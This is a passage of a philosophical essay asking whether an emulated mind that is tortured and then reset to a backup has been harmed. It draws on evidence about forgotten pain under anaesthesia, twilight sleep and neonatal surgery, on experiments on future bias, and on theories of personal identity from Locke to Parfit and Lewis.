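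His view of cows is relevant to a being cut off from its later self. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as existing through time, so it cannot care about one sequence of moments more than another. Its good and bad moments therefore do not combine into a total that is good or bad for the cow. He infers that death does not harm the cow, but he still holds that the cow can be well or badly off at a given moment. So even if the hour of torture does not combine with the rest of the emulation's life into such a total, each moment of it is bad for the one who feels it, as it would be for a cow.

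Unlike a cow, the emulation also remembers its past and has plans for the next day. In the deleted-copy variant, the copy would be right to think that its story, after years of going well, ends in torture. This is a steeper decline than the one Velleman's readers want to avoid.

Some philosophers reject Velleman's view of whole lives. *A new well-being atomism* (2022) defends the position that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments. If so, the torture directly lowers the value of the emulation's life. The no-victim argument would be better suited by the opposite view, that we should assess only how well a life goes overall, not how well off someone is at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* credits Bramble with an argument for this view. The no-victim argument would still need to show that an hour of agony makes no difference to the life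 as a whole.

### Whether to fear pain one will forget

Some medical procedures leave patients conscious, and possibly in pain, but unable to remember the experience afterwards. Carbonell (2014), in *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, argues that such patients have as much reason to fear the pain as if they were going to remember it. On this view, their fear is warranted, as fear of a charging bull is, whether or not the promise of amnesia calms them.

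Carbonell suggests that people who find forgotten pain less frightening may be mistaken about personal identity, about what they are anticipating, or about how to use past evidence. The emulation could make all three mistakes if the operator told it at 8:55 what was coming.

The reset breaks the connection between the forgotten hour and what comes after 10:00, but it leaves the connection between 8:55 and 9:30 intact. At 9:30 the emulation will remember the warning, and may remember having told itself not to worry. So the reset gives it no reason at 8:55 to think that someone else will suffer the pain. Weber, in *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, goes further and bases anticipation on the continuity of experience rather than on identity. On that approach the emulation could anticipate the pain even if there were some doubt about whether it would be the same person.

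A painful operation hurts just as much whether or not the patient remembers it afterwards. This is easy to overlook beforehand, because people often picture themselves that evening, looking back on the operation. If they expect amnesia, they picture having nothing to look back on and feel relieved, when they should still fear the operation itself.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a procedure hurts, then has it five times under a drug that erases all memory of it. The patient remembers no pain and concludes that the procedure probably does not hurt. This is a mistake, because the patient would remember no pain whether or not it hurt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it hurts is now (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), which is still 50 percent. Similarly, the emulation cannot infer from a lifetime of untroubled memories that no operator has ever tortured and reset it.

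Carbonell's conclusion is too strong if fear of a procedure includes fear of its aftermath. On the figures above, the emulation stands to lose 70 if it will remember the hour and 50 if it will not, so the promise of a reset is some comfort. The conclusion is more convincing if it is limited to the pain itself, which accounts for a loss of 50 in both cases.

In an exchange on the website AskPhilosophers (Kind and Rapaport 2011), Amy Kind imagines that you are offered $10,000 to undergo an hour of torture and then take a drug that makes you forget it. She takes our reluctance as a sign that we regard unremembered pain as real pain, and asks whether it would matter if the reward were a million dollars or the torture lasted three weeks. For most people it surely would. If forgotten pain counted for nothing, the length of the torture would matter only because of the time lost, and a day's wages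 would be good pay for an hour. People may feel differently about forgotten pain that is already over, as in Derek Parfit's hospital case.

### Pain and suffering

One could also defend the no-victim argument by granting that the emulation feels pain but denying that it suffers. The distinction is real. The philosopher Adam Shriver notes many published cases of patients who report pain but do not find it unpleasant. Dennett describes people on morphine, and others after a lobotomy, who said that their pain was as intense as ever but that they no longer minded it. If the operator had caused only pain of this kind, the emulation would have much less reason to complain.

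Some accounts of suffering require more than minding pain. The physician Eric Cassell, as Brady quotes him, defined suffering as severe distress associated with events that "threaten the intactness of a person". In his view, it begins when someone perceives that they are about to be destroyed as a person, and lasts until the threat passes or they recover their integrity in some other way. According to Tyler Tate, a critic of this definition, it means that a sufferer must have language, agency, a sense of time, a vision of the future and the ability to find meaning in events. One might then argue that suffering must be part of a life story, and that an hour of pain erased by a reset is only bad sensation.

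The emulation meets all of Cassell's requirements during the hour. At 9:30 it remembers its life before 9:00 and knows that someone is hurting it on purpose. It dreads the next half hour and may wonder whether it will ever see its friends again. Cassell's account requires the sufferer to have a sense of the future, but not to be right about it. A hostage who expects to die at dawn suffers all night, even if the kidnappers planned all along to release everyone. On this account, the emulation's suffering ends once the threat is gone, but it still took place.

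Telling the emulation about the reset at 9:30 might not help much. It could take comfort that its life would go on undamaged, but it could also see the erasure as another threat to its intactness. By Cassell's definition, the news would then add to its suffering.

Tate objects that Cassell's requirements rule out suffering in newborns and in children with severe cognitive impairments, though we give newborns anaesthetics so that they will not suffer. On Brady's less demanding account, someone suffers if they have an unpleasant experience and want it not to be happening. Some critics think even this requires too much of infants and animals, who may be unable to have attitudes towards their own experiences. The emulation has an adult's mind, so it suffers on both accounts.

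Pain may depend on memory in one way. Dennett mentions a suggestion by a researcher named Brazier that anaesthesia may result from a memory disturbance so severe that patients forget each moment as it passes. They could then never finish recognising a pain as pain, and so might not feel it. A defender of the no-victim argument could ask why forgetting after an hour should be so different. Immediate forgetting would prevent the pain from forming, whereas the reset comes after the emulation has felt it for an hour. If the operator reset the emulation every tenth of a second, it might never feel pain. If the resets came every few seconds, it might feel pain but have no time to dread what was coming, and Cassell would perhaps not call that suffering. An hour is long enough for both pain and dread.

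## What do surgery and experiments tell us about forgotten pain?

Ordinary surgery can produce effects similar to those of Dennett's imaginary mixture of curare and an amnestic. A general anaesthetic makes the patient unconscious, relieves pain and stops new memories from forming, and for many operations the anaesthetist adds a drug that paralyses the muscles. But it takes less anaesthetic to block memory than to cause unconsciousness, so a lightly anaesthetised patient can be awake for a time and remember nothing of it later.

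In mice, researchers have almost completely separated sedation from memory loss. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes mice that lack one of the several types of brain receptor on which the anaesthetic etomidate acts. Etomidate sedated these mice as heavily as it sedated ordinary mice, but it did not impair their memory.

A patient who remembers nothing of an operation may have been unconscious, or may have been awake and forgotten it. The same doubt arises in sleep research. In *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, researchers woke healthy men from sedation and from natural sleep and asked what they had been experiencing. When a man recalled nothing, they concluded only that he had amnesia, not that he had been unconscious.

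### Patients who respond and do not remember

To find out whether a patient is awake during an operation, someone has to ask at the time, but a paralysed patient cannot answer. In the 1970s an anaesthetist named Tunstall introduced the isolated forearm technique, which lets the patient respond with one hand. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm, tightly enough to keep the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still move that hand. The anaesthetist then asks the patient to squeeze, and to squeeze twice if in pain.

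*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports a test of 260 adults soon after an anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into their windpipes. Twelve squeezed a hand on command, and five of those twelve signalled that they were in pain. Researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation.

Younger patients respond more often. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022), Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 at the same stage, and 37 responded to commands. About half of those 37 also signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, although one patient clearly recalled the surgery.

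Lennertz and colleagues ran their test before surgery began. The best figures for the operation itself come from *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 22 earlier studies. In the studies that kept testing until the end of surgery, 208 of 666 patients responded at some point after the first ten minutes. Across all 22 studies, 393 of 1,131 patients responded at some stage. Researchers asked 485 patients afterwards what they remembered, and 30 recalled something of the surgery.

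These studies don't show that a third of surgical patients are awake. Linassi and colleagues rated most of them as poor, and in many the patients had only light anaesthesia. In a 1993 study, 29 of 30 women having caesarean sections responded to the hand test, and none remembered doing so. In a 1997 study, none of the 68 patients responded, yet five later recalled the surgery, so the hand test, like memory, can miss episodes of awareness.

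The meaning of a squeeze is also uncertain. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that patients with a free hand almost never use it to attract attention. They move their fingers when told to and otherwise lie still, which would be surprising if they were in agony. Some squeezes may also be just reactions to a voice. When Lennertz and colleagues read patients nonsense statements as well as real commands, thirteen patients moved only after the command, but four moved only after the nonsense. Patients under light anaesthesia without a paralysing drug often jerk when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 such patients in total, nobody obeyed a command. Pandit suspects that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the brain keeps sending signals for movements that do not happen.

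A second squeeze to signal pain is harder to dismiss, since the patient has to understand a question and choose an answer. The numbers are small, and nobody knows how bad the pain was. Still, we can reasonably conclude that some people feel pain under anaesthesia, signal it, and don't remember it by the evening.

Patients who do remember are much rarer. A national audit in the United Kingdom, which Pandit cites, put accidental awareness at about 1 in 8,000 operations with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. Patients found the paralysis more distressing than the pain, because they had felt pain before but not paralysis. Some described feeling entombed, and some developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Forgetting would have spared these patients a great deal of harm.

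### Twilight sleep

Doctors have also deliberately blocked the memory of pain while leaving much of the pain itself. In Freiburg in the early 1900s, Carl Gauss and Bernhard Krönig gave women in labour morphine, which dulled the pain, and repeated doses of scopolamine, which stops memories from forming. They called this state *Dämmerschlaf*, or twilight sleep. Gauss set the dose by testing the woman's memory. He showed her an object, showed it to her again about half an hour later, and gave her more scopolamine if she remembered it.

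Many of the women screamed and thrashed. Nurses covered the women's eyes and plugged their ears, because a bright light or a loud noise might leave an isolated memory. They also put the women in padded beds to keep them from hurting themselves. Afterwards many mothers said the birth had been painless. American women began campaigning for the method in 1914 and founded a National Twilight Sleep Association. Some American hospitals were still using scopolamine in labour in the 1960s.

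Women who knew about the forgotten pain could have minded it and still campaigned for twilight sleep, because the usual alternative was a labour with little pain relief that they would remember. Anyone who thinks that the pain and the memory are both bad would prefer twilight sleep to that. The mothers' praise is also weak evidence about the pain, because the drug had kept them from remembering it. Epidurals, which relieve the pain itself, have since replaced twilight sleep, and it is hard to imagine a woman today considering scopolamine just as good.

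### Operating on infants

Until the 1980s, surgeons in many hospitals operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, often after the babies had been given a paralysing drug. Doctors defended this by arguing that anaesthetics could kill a fragile baby, that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, and that a baby would not remember the operation. In 1985 surgeons in Washington, D.C. operated on the heart of a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, who had received a paralysing drug but no pain relief. He died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned from his medical records how the operation had been done and made the case public.

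The danger of the drugs was a serious reason, at least when anaesthetists had less experience with very small babies, and it has nothing to do with memory. The other two reasons reinforced each other. A doctor who was not sure that babies felt nothing could take comfort in the thought that they would forget the pain, and because they did forget it, none of them could later tell the doctor that they had felt it.

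Medical opinion changed largely because of evidence about the effects of the pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial in which premature babies had a heart operation under nitrous oxide (a weak anaesthetic) and a drug derived from curare. Half of them also received fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. The babies who didn't receive it had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications after surgery. Ten years later, Anna Taddio and colleagues found that boys circumcised without pain relief reacted more strongly to vaccinations at four to six months than uncircumcised boys did.

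Babies forget an operation in that they can never describe it, but it can still change how they respond to pain. This is a good answer to the doctors who relied on forgetting. It helps less with the reset case, because loading the 9:00 state removes these changes along with the memory. Someone who objected to the old practice only because of its after-effects would have no objection to what the operator did.

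Few people object to operating on babies without pain relief only because it might have lasting effects. Even if a surgeon could guarantee that a painful operation would leave no lasting effect on a baby, parents would still insist on a painkiller that was free and perfectly safe. They would be outraged if the surgeon said there was no need for it.

### The exchange over awareness during surgery

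In 2014 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an exchange about patients who wake during surgery. The philosopher Walter Glannon opened it with the case of a patient who becomes aware, feels pain until the anaesthetist notices and puts him under again, and afterwards remembers nothing. Glannon held that the pain harmed this patient, but only while he felt it.

On this view, a reset prevents further harm but comes too late to prevent the harm done during the hour. Glannon thought the further harm was often greater. He cited a study in which as many as 70 percent of patients who remembered waking during surgery developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Even so, he thought a doctor should not tell a patient before major surgery that pain would not be bad for her if she forgot it.

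Glannon also thought that memory affects how much a patient suffers during the operation. Much of what is bad about pain is the fear of more pain, and a patient who cannot remember the last few minutes has less reason to fear the next few. A drug that stops memories from forming might therefore spare the patient some suffering at the time. A reset cannot do this, because the emulation's memory works normally until 10:00, so at 9:30 it knows what the next half hour will be like.

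In *Fiddling with memory*, the anaesthetist Andrew Davidson (2014) pointed out another limit of the drugs. The sedatives propofol and midazolam interfere only with memories of what happens after the patient receives them, and nobody had shown that any drug could erase an established memory in humans. Glannon had described a woman who became very upset during a biopsy when she overheard that her tissue sample was cancerous. The anaesthetist immediately gave her propofol, and she later could not recall the episode. If Davidson is right, the drug can't have erased a memory that had already formed, though it may have interrupted one that was still forming. The operator, by contrast, can let the emulation form memories normally for the whole hour and erase them all afterwards.

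Sedated patients are an imperfect guide to the standard case, because midazolam makes people calm and drowsy as well as forgetful. A patient who winces and then forgets may never have been in the state that the emulation is in at 9:30. Judging by these patients, we would probably underestimate how bad the emulation's hour is.

Glannon had assumed that the harm depends on phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience. In *The harm of intraoperative awareness*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) suggested that access consciousness may matter more. A person is access conscious of something when the information is available for them to use, typically by reporting it. Levy's evidence came from pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognise that they are in pain but are not bothered by it. If the harm of pain lay in the feeling, he reasoned, these people should be as badly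 off as anyone else in pain.

Glannon (2014), in *Intraoperative awareness*, replied that midazolam might have a similar calming effect, but that this would not show that pain has no felt quality. He added that patients can be aware to different degrees, depending on how much information the brain combines. Levy's example also seems open to another reading, in which ordinary pain has an unpleasant feel that is missing in asymbolia. On that reading, the feeling would matter.

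Whichever of them is right, the emulation is conscious in both ways. At 9:30 it feels the pain and can describe it, think about it and beg the operator to stop. Access consciousness at 9:30 depends on what the emulation can do then, even if, as a defender of the no-victim argument might say, the pain stops being access conscious at 10:00, when the emulation can no longer report it. Similarly, a patient who squeezes twice to signal pain has reported it, even if she denies that evening that she felt anything.

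### When doctors let patients feel pain and forget it

Salis and Brenna discuss two further points that Davidson made. The first is that perfect amnesia already exists, since infants and some people with dementia cannot form long-term memories. The second is that doctors already behave as if some pain is acceptable when the patient will forget it. For example, they use conscious sedation for procedures such as setting a broken bone. The patient is drowsy and may wince or cry out, but cannot recall it even a short time later.

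Salis and Brenna place conscious sedation between full general anaesthesia and amnesia with no pain relief. They believe no doctor anywhere practises the latter. They think conscious sedation can be justified because painkillers have risks of their own, including slowed breathing and dependence. A doctor can give enough painkiller to keep the pain from doing physical damage, then use an amnestic so that any remaining pain does not become a lasting memory. This is a compromise between two bad things. If a doctor thought forgotten pain was harmless, the only reason to weigh it against the painkiller's risks would be to prevent physical damage.

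Part of their article gives the no-victim argument some support. They say that felt pain and remembered pain can each harm a patient, but they define harm as a *lasting* fall in well-being below an acceptable level. Most of their examples of harm from felt pain are physical, such as a stroke caused by a surge in blood pressure. They even consider treating the blood pressure and other bodily reactions directly and leaving the pain untreated. After the reset, the emulation has no physical damage and no bad memories, so on a strict reading of the definition it has not been harmed.

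Salis and Brenna adopted this definition for a practical reason. Doctors have a duty to do no harm, and if every pain counted as harm, they could not give a vaccination. The definition was never meant to settle a case as different as an hour of torture. Salis and Brenna also say that once the pain is no longer doing physical damage, reducing it further is "a purely ethical imperative". It could be an imperative for the patient's sake only if the pain mattered to the patient in its own right.

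A defender could still agree that doctors should not rely on amnesia but argue that this is only because the amnesia is incomplete. Salis and Brenna note that midazolam blocks conscious memories but not necessarily implicit ones, which affect what people feel and do without their knowing why. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, also says that patients who recall nothing may have implicit memories of surgery. Observing real patients can't rule out the defender's argument, because no real patient has ever forgotten an operation as completely as a reset emulation forgets the hour. Someone asking about imaginary patients can at least stipulate that the forgetting is permanent.

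### Parfit's hospital case

The best-known imaginary patient comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You are in hospital for an excruciating operation, which you must have while awake and without anaesthetic. Afterwards, the staff will give you a drug that makes you forget the last few hours. You wake up in bed and cannot remember going to sleep, so you ask the nurse whether you have had your operation. The nurse knows that you are one of two patients but not which one. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, and the other will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. While the nurse goes to check, which patient do you hope you are?

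Parfit thought that people would hope to be the patient who had suffered for ten hours the day before. Philosophers call this future bias, a preference for pain to be in one's past rather than one's future, even when that means more pain over one's whole life. Parfit included the drug because memories of pain can themselves be painful, and he wanted the comparison to be only between past and future pain.

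Lee and colleagues tested in 2022 whether the amnesia makes a difference. As Shardlow and colleagues describe the study, adults imagined being disoriented and not knowing whether they had already had ten painful events or still had one to come. If the memories of the ten events would never return, most people hoped they had already had the ten. If the memories would soon return, there was no clear preference. In an earlier study without amnesia, Lee and colleagues had found that adults preferred pain to be in the past rather than the future when the amounts were equal, but usually not when the past pain was larger.

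So people mind a large past pain much less when they will not remember it. This may be because a memory about to return is something unpleasant that still lies ahead, which is a simpler explanation than that they give forgotten pain no weight. Someone who thinks the pain and the memory are both bad, but cares most about what is still to come, would answer the same way.

### Ten forgotten hours or one remembered hour

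Shardlow and colleagues separated pain from memory by putting both options in the past or both in the future. They asked 325 adults to imagine having an invented illness, Denbora syndrome, which comes in two forms. The treatment for one is an hour of intensely painful radiation, which the patient forgets at first but remembers after a night's sleep. The treatment for the other lasts ten hours and hurts just as intensely, but the memory never returns. Both treatments always work, and they are equally risky. Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come. Others imagined that it was over, but that they could not yet remember it and did not know which one they had had.

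Of the 163 people who imagined the pain in the future, 19 preferred the ten forgotten hours (12 percent), compared with 55 of the 162 who imagined it in the past (34 percent). The wording of the question may also have mattered, although its effect fell just short of statistical significance. Among those who imagined the pain in the past, 33 of the 81 asked what news they hoped to hear preferred the ten hours, compared with 22 of the 81 asked which patient they would rather be. Shardlow and colleagues suggest that the second question may lead people to think about their lives as a whole.

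Only 12 percent chose ten hours of pain they would forget over one hour of agony they would remember, which counts against the no-victim argument. If the forgotten hours took nothing from a patient but time, most people would surely give up a day to avoid the agony and the memory of it. Some may have chosen the single hour because they would dread the longer treatment, as Shardlow and colleagues acknowledge. That explanation would not apply to the emulation in the standard case, which has no warning and so no dread before 9:00. But it is hard to see why anyone would dread ten hours of pain more than one unless they thought the pain itself would be bad.

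In a second experiment, 89 adults imagined only past treatment and could say they had no preference. Forty-two hoped for the remembered hour, 29 hoped for the ten forgotten hours, and 18 had no preference. Shardlow and colleagues then asked how long the preferred treatment would have to be before people changed their minds. Among the 29, about 60 percent switched by the time the forgotten treatment reached 25 hours. These people gave forgotten pain some weight, but less than remembered pain. About a quarter of the 29 said they would never switch, even at 100 hours. Shardlow and colleagues regard this group, about 8 percent of all participants, as the people who most clearly gave past pain no weight.

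About a quarter of the 42 who chose the remembered hour also said they would never switch, even if the remembered treatment also lasted ten hours. They seem to have wanted the memory for its own sake, or at least to have distrusted a gap in their memory. Six of the 42 said their main reason was that they would rather not forget parts of their lives, even bad ones. People like this would see a reset as one more thing the operator had done to them, rather than as a way of sparing them.

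Five participants chose the remembered hour because they thought ten hours of pain might have lasting effects on the mind or body, although they had been told that neither treatment was worse for their health. Their answer is a reason for caution about thought experiments like these, because people find it hard to believe in pain that leaves no trace. Some of readers' horror at the reset case may come from the same disbelief, and a defender of the no-victim argument can fairly ask them to set that part aside.

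### What a preference about the past can show

A patient can hope to have had the ten-hour operation yesterday without believing that it was harmless. Suppose the nurse talks to Parfit's patient on a Wednesday. On Monday, when both operations lay ahead, the patient would have preferred the one-hour operation on Thursday to the ten-hour one on Tuesday. By Wednesday the patient hopes for the opposite. If these preferences measured how bad each operation was, the longer one would have been worse on Monday and better on Wednesday. It is more plausible that neither operation became better or worse, and that the patient cares more about what is still to come.

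People show the same bias about experiences much milder than surgery. In studies by Greene and colleagues, summarised by Shardlow and colleagues, people imagined an astronaut on a long voyage who either had already eaten a meal they detested or still had to eat it. Most preferred ten such meals in the past to one in the future. This preference doesn't imply that the ten meals tasted fine.

Part of our bias towards the future may come from a habit of not worrying about what we cannot change. When Latham and colleagues told people a story in which they could affect the past, fewer of them showed this bias. The habit is reasonable for someone deciding what to do next, but it has no bearing on whether the operator should have tortured the emulation, since at 8:59 the operator could have chosen not to.

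Future bias is also much weaker when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagined living in exile and hearing that his mother, far away, was dying and would suffer for months. He then hears that the first report was wrong, and that she has already suffered for those months and died. He thought this would be little or no relief. Anyone judging whether the operator wronged the emulation is also considering someone else's pain. The restored emulation might be glad that its hour of torture was over, as most of us would be, but a friend who heard about it would be appalled.

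One group in the second experiment does not fit this picture. Of the 29 people who hoped for the ten forgotten hours, seven said that past pain they would never remember was not unpleasant for them because it was over and done with, which is a plain case of future bias. Ten others said that if they could not remember the pain, then in some sense it had not happened to them. These ten may have thought that the patient on the table was someone else, without thinking that the pain was any less bad for that person.

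## Is the restored emulation the one who suffered?

The idea that forgotten pain happened to someone else has a precedent in John Locke's theory of personal identity. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued that consciousness of the past makes someone the same person at two different times. If he was right, the emulation that wakes at 10:00 is not the person who was in pain at 9:30.

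### Locke and Reid on forgetting

For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking being at different times and places. You are the same person as whoever did or felt something in the past if you are now conscious of doing or feeling it. Having the same body or soul makes no difference. If Socrates awake knows nothing of what Socrates asleep was thinking, they are one man, meaning one living human being, but two persons. Locke wrote that punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeping one's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for his twin's actions because the two look alike. He also held that someone who has lost all memory of doing something, beyond recovery, is still the same man who did it but not the same person.

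The restored emulation cannot become conscious of the hour of torture, so by Locke's test it is not the person who suffered. But this only means that someone else suffered, as with the earlier appeal to identity, just as one twin in Locke's comparison is innocent because the other committed the act. Locke also thought that a self is conscious of pleasure and pain and is therefore concerned for itself. The emulation running at 9:30 is certainly a self of that kind, since it is begging the operator to stop.

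Historians disagree about almost every part of Locke's theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. Lex Newman, for example, thinks Locke was describing how we judge that we are the same as some earlier person, not what makes us the same person. On that reading, the theory implies only that the restored emulation could not tell that it had suffered, which nobody disputes.

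The best-known objection to Locke's test comes from Thomas Reid, whom Speaks quotes in *Thomas Reid on personal identity* (2006). Reid imagined a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. Late in life, as a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general does not remember the flogging, so by the same test he is not the boy.

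Reid concluded that memory is evidence of who we are but does not make us who we are. He wrote of a past action, "I might have done it, though I did not remember it." The restored emulation could likewise be the one who was tortured, though it does not remember the torture. Reid also objected that Locke's theory would make someone who forgot things often enough "two or twenty different persons".

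### From a chain to a fork

Later philosophers repaired Locke's theory by allowing indirect links. The general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered being the boy, so the general and the boy are the same person even though the general has forgotten the flogging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that memory alone still leaves gaps, because nobody remembers dreamless sleep. Most defenders therefore include other ways in which earlier mental states cause later ones. For instance, your beliefs, intentions and character last through the night. Chains of such links provide the psychological continuity that the memory condition refers to.

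The repair works for the general because his life never branches, but the standard case branches at 9:00. At 9:30 the emulation has all the memories, beliefs and plans it had at 9:00, and so does the restored emulation at 10:01. But the restored emulation's mental states come directly from those at 9:00 and inherit nothing from the hour of torture. Both runs are therefore continuous with the 9:00 emulation but not with each other.

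Two runs can each be continuous with the 9:00 emulation without being continuous with each other, but they can't both be identical to it without being identical to each other. If the 9:00 emulation is the one who suffers at 9:30, and is also the one who wakes at 10:00, then the one who wakes is the one who suffered. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the runs is not the 9:00 emulation, or that there was more than one person at 9:00.

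Philosophers study the same puzzle under the name "fission." In the usual example, surgeons transplant the two halves of your brain into two empty heads, and both of the resulting people are continuous with you. You are one person, so you can't be both of them. A common solution is that a future person is you only if nobody else at that time is continuous with you. You would then survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other, but not if they transplanted both.

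This rule has an odd result for resets, because the two runs never overlap in time. At 9:30 only the tortured run is continuous with the 9:00 emulation, and at 10:01 only the restored run is. Taken literally, the rule implies that both are the 9:00 emulation, so the restored emulation did suffer. In the deleted-copy variant, the original and the copy run side by side for an hour, so during that hour neither is the 9:00 emulation, which would have stopped existing just because someone copied it. It is hard to believe that identity depends on whether the operator runs the two at the same time or one after the other. Resch (2013), in a mailing-list discussion of erased torture, called restoring and duplicating physically symmetric, since one spreads experiences across time and the other across space.

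Some sleeping pills create a similar fork in a person's life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes taking pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half hour, he was psychologically continuous with his past self but not with the man who would wake up in his bed. He called this being on a psychological "branch-line". If he solved a practical problem then, he would not wake up with the intention to act on it, so he had to write himself a letter, as he would to somebody else, and leave it where he would notice it. He once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

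Suppose a burglar had come in during that half hour and hurt him. In the morning, most of us would say that the burglar had attacked Parfit and that he couldn't remember it. A few philosophers might say that the victim was someone else, who no longer existed, but no one would deny that the burglar had hurt someone.

The parallel isn't exact. The same brain that had been awake on the branch-line woke up afterward, and the letter could be read in the morning because the room was still there. The operator leaves no letter, and the 9:00 copy contains nothing from the hour that followed.

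### Who was in pain at 9:30

Philosophers could describe the standard case in at least five ways. The table lists the victim under each description, assuming that the operator wronged whoever was in pain.

| View | The victim | Who wakes at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | The emulation | The same emulation, missing an hour |
| Death and replacement | Someone who stopped existing at 10:00 | Someone else, with the same memories up to 9:00 |
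| Two persons with a shared past | One of two persons who shared a life until 9:00 | The other one |
| No deep fact | Whoever was in pain, whether or not we call them the restored emulation | Someone continuous with the 9:00 emulation |
| Same hardware | The person tied to that computer | The same person, if the operator uses the same computer |

The amnesia view is the natural one for the drug variant and for Parfit's pills. Parfit wrote about his relation to "myself tomorrow", although he thought it was in some respects like a relation to another person. If the view also holds for a reset, the victim still exists at 10:01 and feels fine.

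One difference counts against extending the amnesia view to the reset. After ordinary amnesia, the brain that has forgotten the pain developed from the brain that felt it. After a reset, nothing about the emulation at 10:01 came from the emulation at 9:59. A defender of the amnesia view can answer that the two are connected because both came from the 9:00 emulation. That connection is real, but Lefty and Righty are connected in the same way, and nobody thinks that Lefty feels Righty's pain.

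If that difference is decisive, the sufferer died at 10:00. Resch thought so, and wrote that erasing the memory of torture is equivalent to torturing people and then killing them, "just without leaving a body behind". People who hold this view often picture the victim as a temporary person who existed for only an hour, which fits the deleted copy but may get the standard case backwards. In the standard case, the operator only made a backup at 9:00, and the emulation that begged for mercy at 9:30 had been running without a break all morning, so if either emulation is the newcomer, it is the one restored from storage at 10:00.

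Philosophers who think survival depends on psychological continuity disagree about whether loading a stored copy is enough. Sydney Shoemaker thought that a person could move to another body if someone transferred all their mental states to its brain, and Peter Unger denied this. If Unger's doubts apply to saved states too, the restored emulation is not even the one that existed at 9:00. In that case, the operator tortured the original emulation, killed it and replaced it with a copy.

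David Lewis avoided choosing between the branches by counting two persons from the start. He thought that two persons could share a stretch of life, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, discusses a kind of survival insurance from a book by Justin Leiber. Someone records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. On Lewis's account, one person dies in the accident, and another, who shared the first one's whole life up to the recording, carries on after a gap. With torture in place of the accident, this is very nearly the standard case. The victim is then someone who had lived every day of the emulation's life up to 9:00.

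Lewis thought that such insurance would give most of us the survival we want. Two persons who share a stage of life also share their thoughts during it, so neither can wish then for its own survival in particular. They can wish for at least one of them to survive, or for both to. The insurance grants only the first, weaker wish, and Lewis inferred that anyone who would be satisfied with it mainly has that wish. Parfit objected that the one who dies then has to be content with somebody else's survival.

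Even if Lewis was right about survival, his reasoning does not carry over to pain. The matching weak wish would be for at least one of us to escape torture. The reset satisfies that wish, since the restored emulation escapes, but hardly anyone would settle for it. If I learned that my life was about to divide and that one branch led to torture, I would want to prevent that branch, however pleasant the other one was.

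Lewis's account also strangely implies that the number of persons present at 9:00 depends on whether the operator later loads the copy. Baber (2024) avoids this by proposing that there is one person before a fission and two afterwards, each of whom *was* that person, and that the question of how many there were all along has no answer. The tortured emulation and the restored one would each be right to say that it was the emulation at 9:00, and the one in pain would be just as real.

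According to Parfit (1993), in *The indeterminacy of identity*, questions about who is identical to whom are empty when a life branches. On his view, what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, and one person can have those relations to several later people. We know what the emulation in pain inherited from 9:00, and we know that it passed nothing on to the restored emulation. If we then ask whether they are the same person, we are only choosing how to describe what we already know. Parfit's view makes it optional to tell the restored emulation "this happened to you", but someone was still in agony at 9:30.

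Some philosophers tie identity to the body instead. Animalists hold that human people are organisms and survive as organisms do, whatever happens to their memories. Their view does not apply directly to an emulation, which is not an organism, but it allows for inorganic people such as intelligent robots. Someone with similar instincts might say that an emulation is the computer that runs it, or at least that it cannot survive without that computer. The restored emulation would then be the one who suffered, if the operator used the same computer. This theory is unattractive because operators can move a running program to another computer without interrupting it, and it seems wrong that an emulation would die in the move without noticing. One computer could also run two emulations that had never heard of each other, and identifying both with the computer would make them one person.

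A few philosophers, including Bertrand Russell and Unger at some point in their careers, have argued that we do not exist at all. If so, torture never has a victim, with or without a reset. The no-victim argument needs a theory on which ordinary torture has a victim but torture followed by a reset does not. Theories of identity are badly suited to provide one, because they are about when else whoever is in pain at 9:30 exists, and so they assume that someone is in pain at 9:30. Some even risk implying that there are too many sufferers. If people and their bodies are different things, for example, it is hard to explain why a drugged person's body doesn't feel the pain as well.

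The no-victim argument can seem to escape this by relying on two incompatible views. Its defender can say that the reset killed no one because the emulation is alive and well at 10:01, which assumes that the restored emulation is the one who suffered. But to say that the operator did not torture that emulation because someone else was in pain, the defender has to assume that it is not the one who suffered.

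### Williams and the fear of tomorrow's torture

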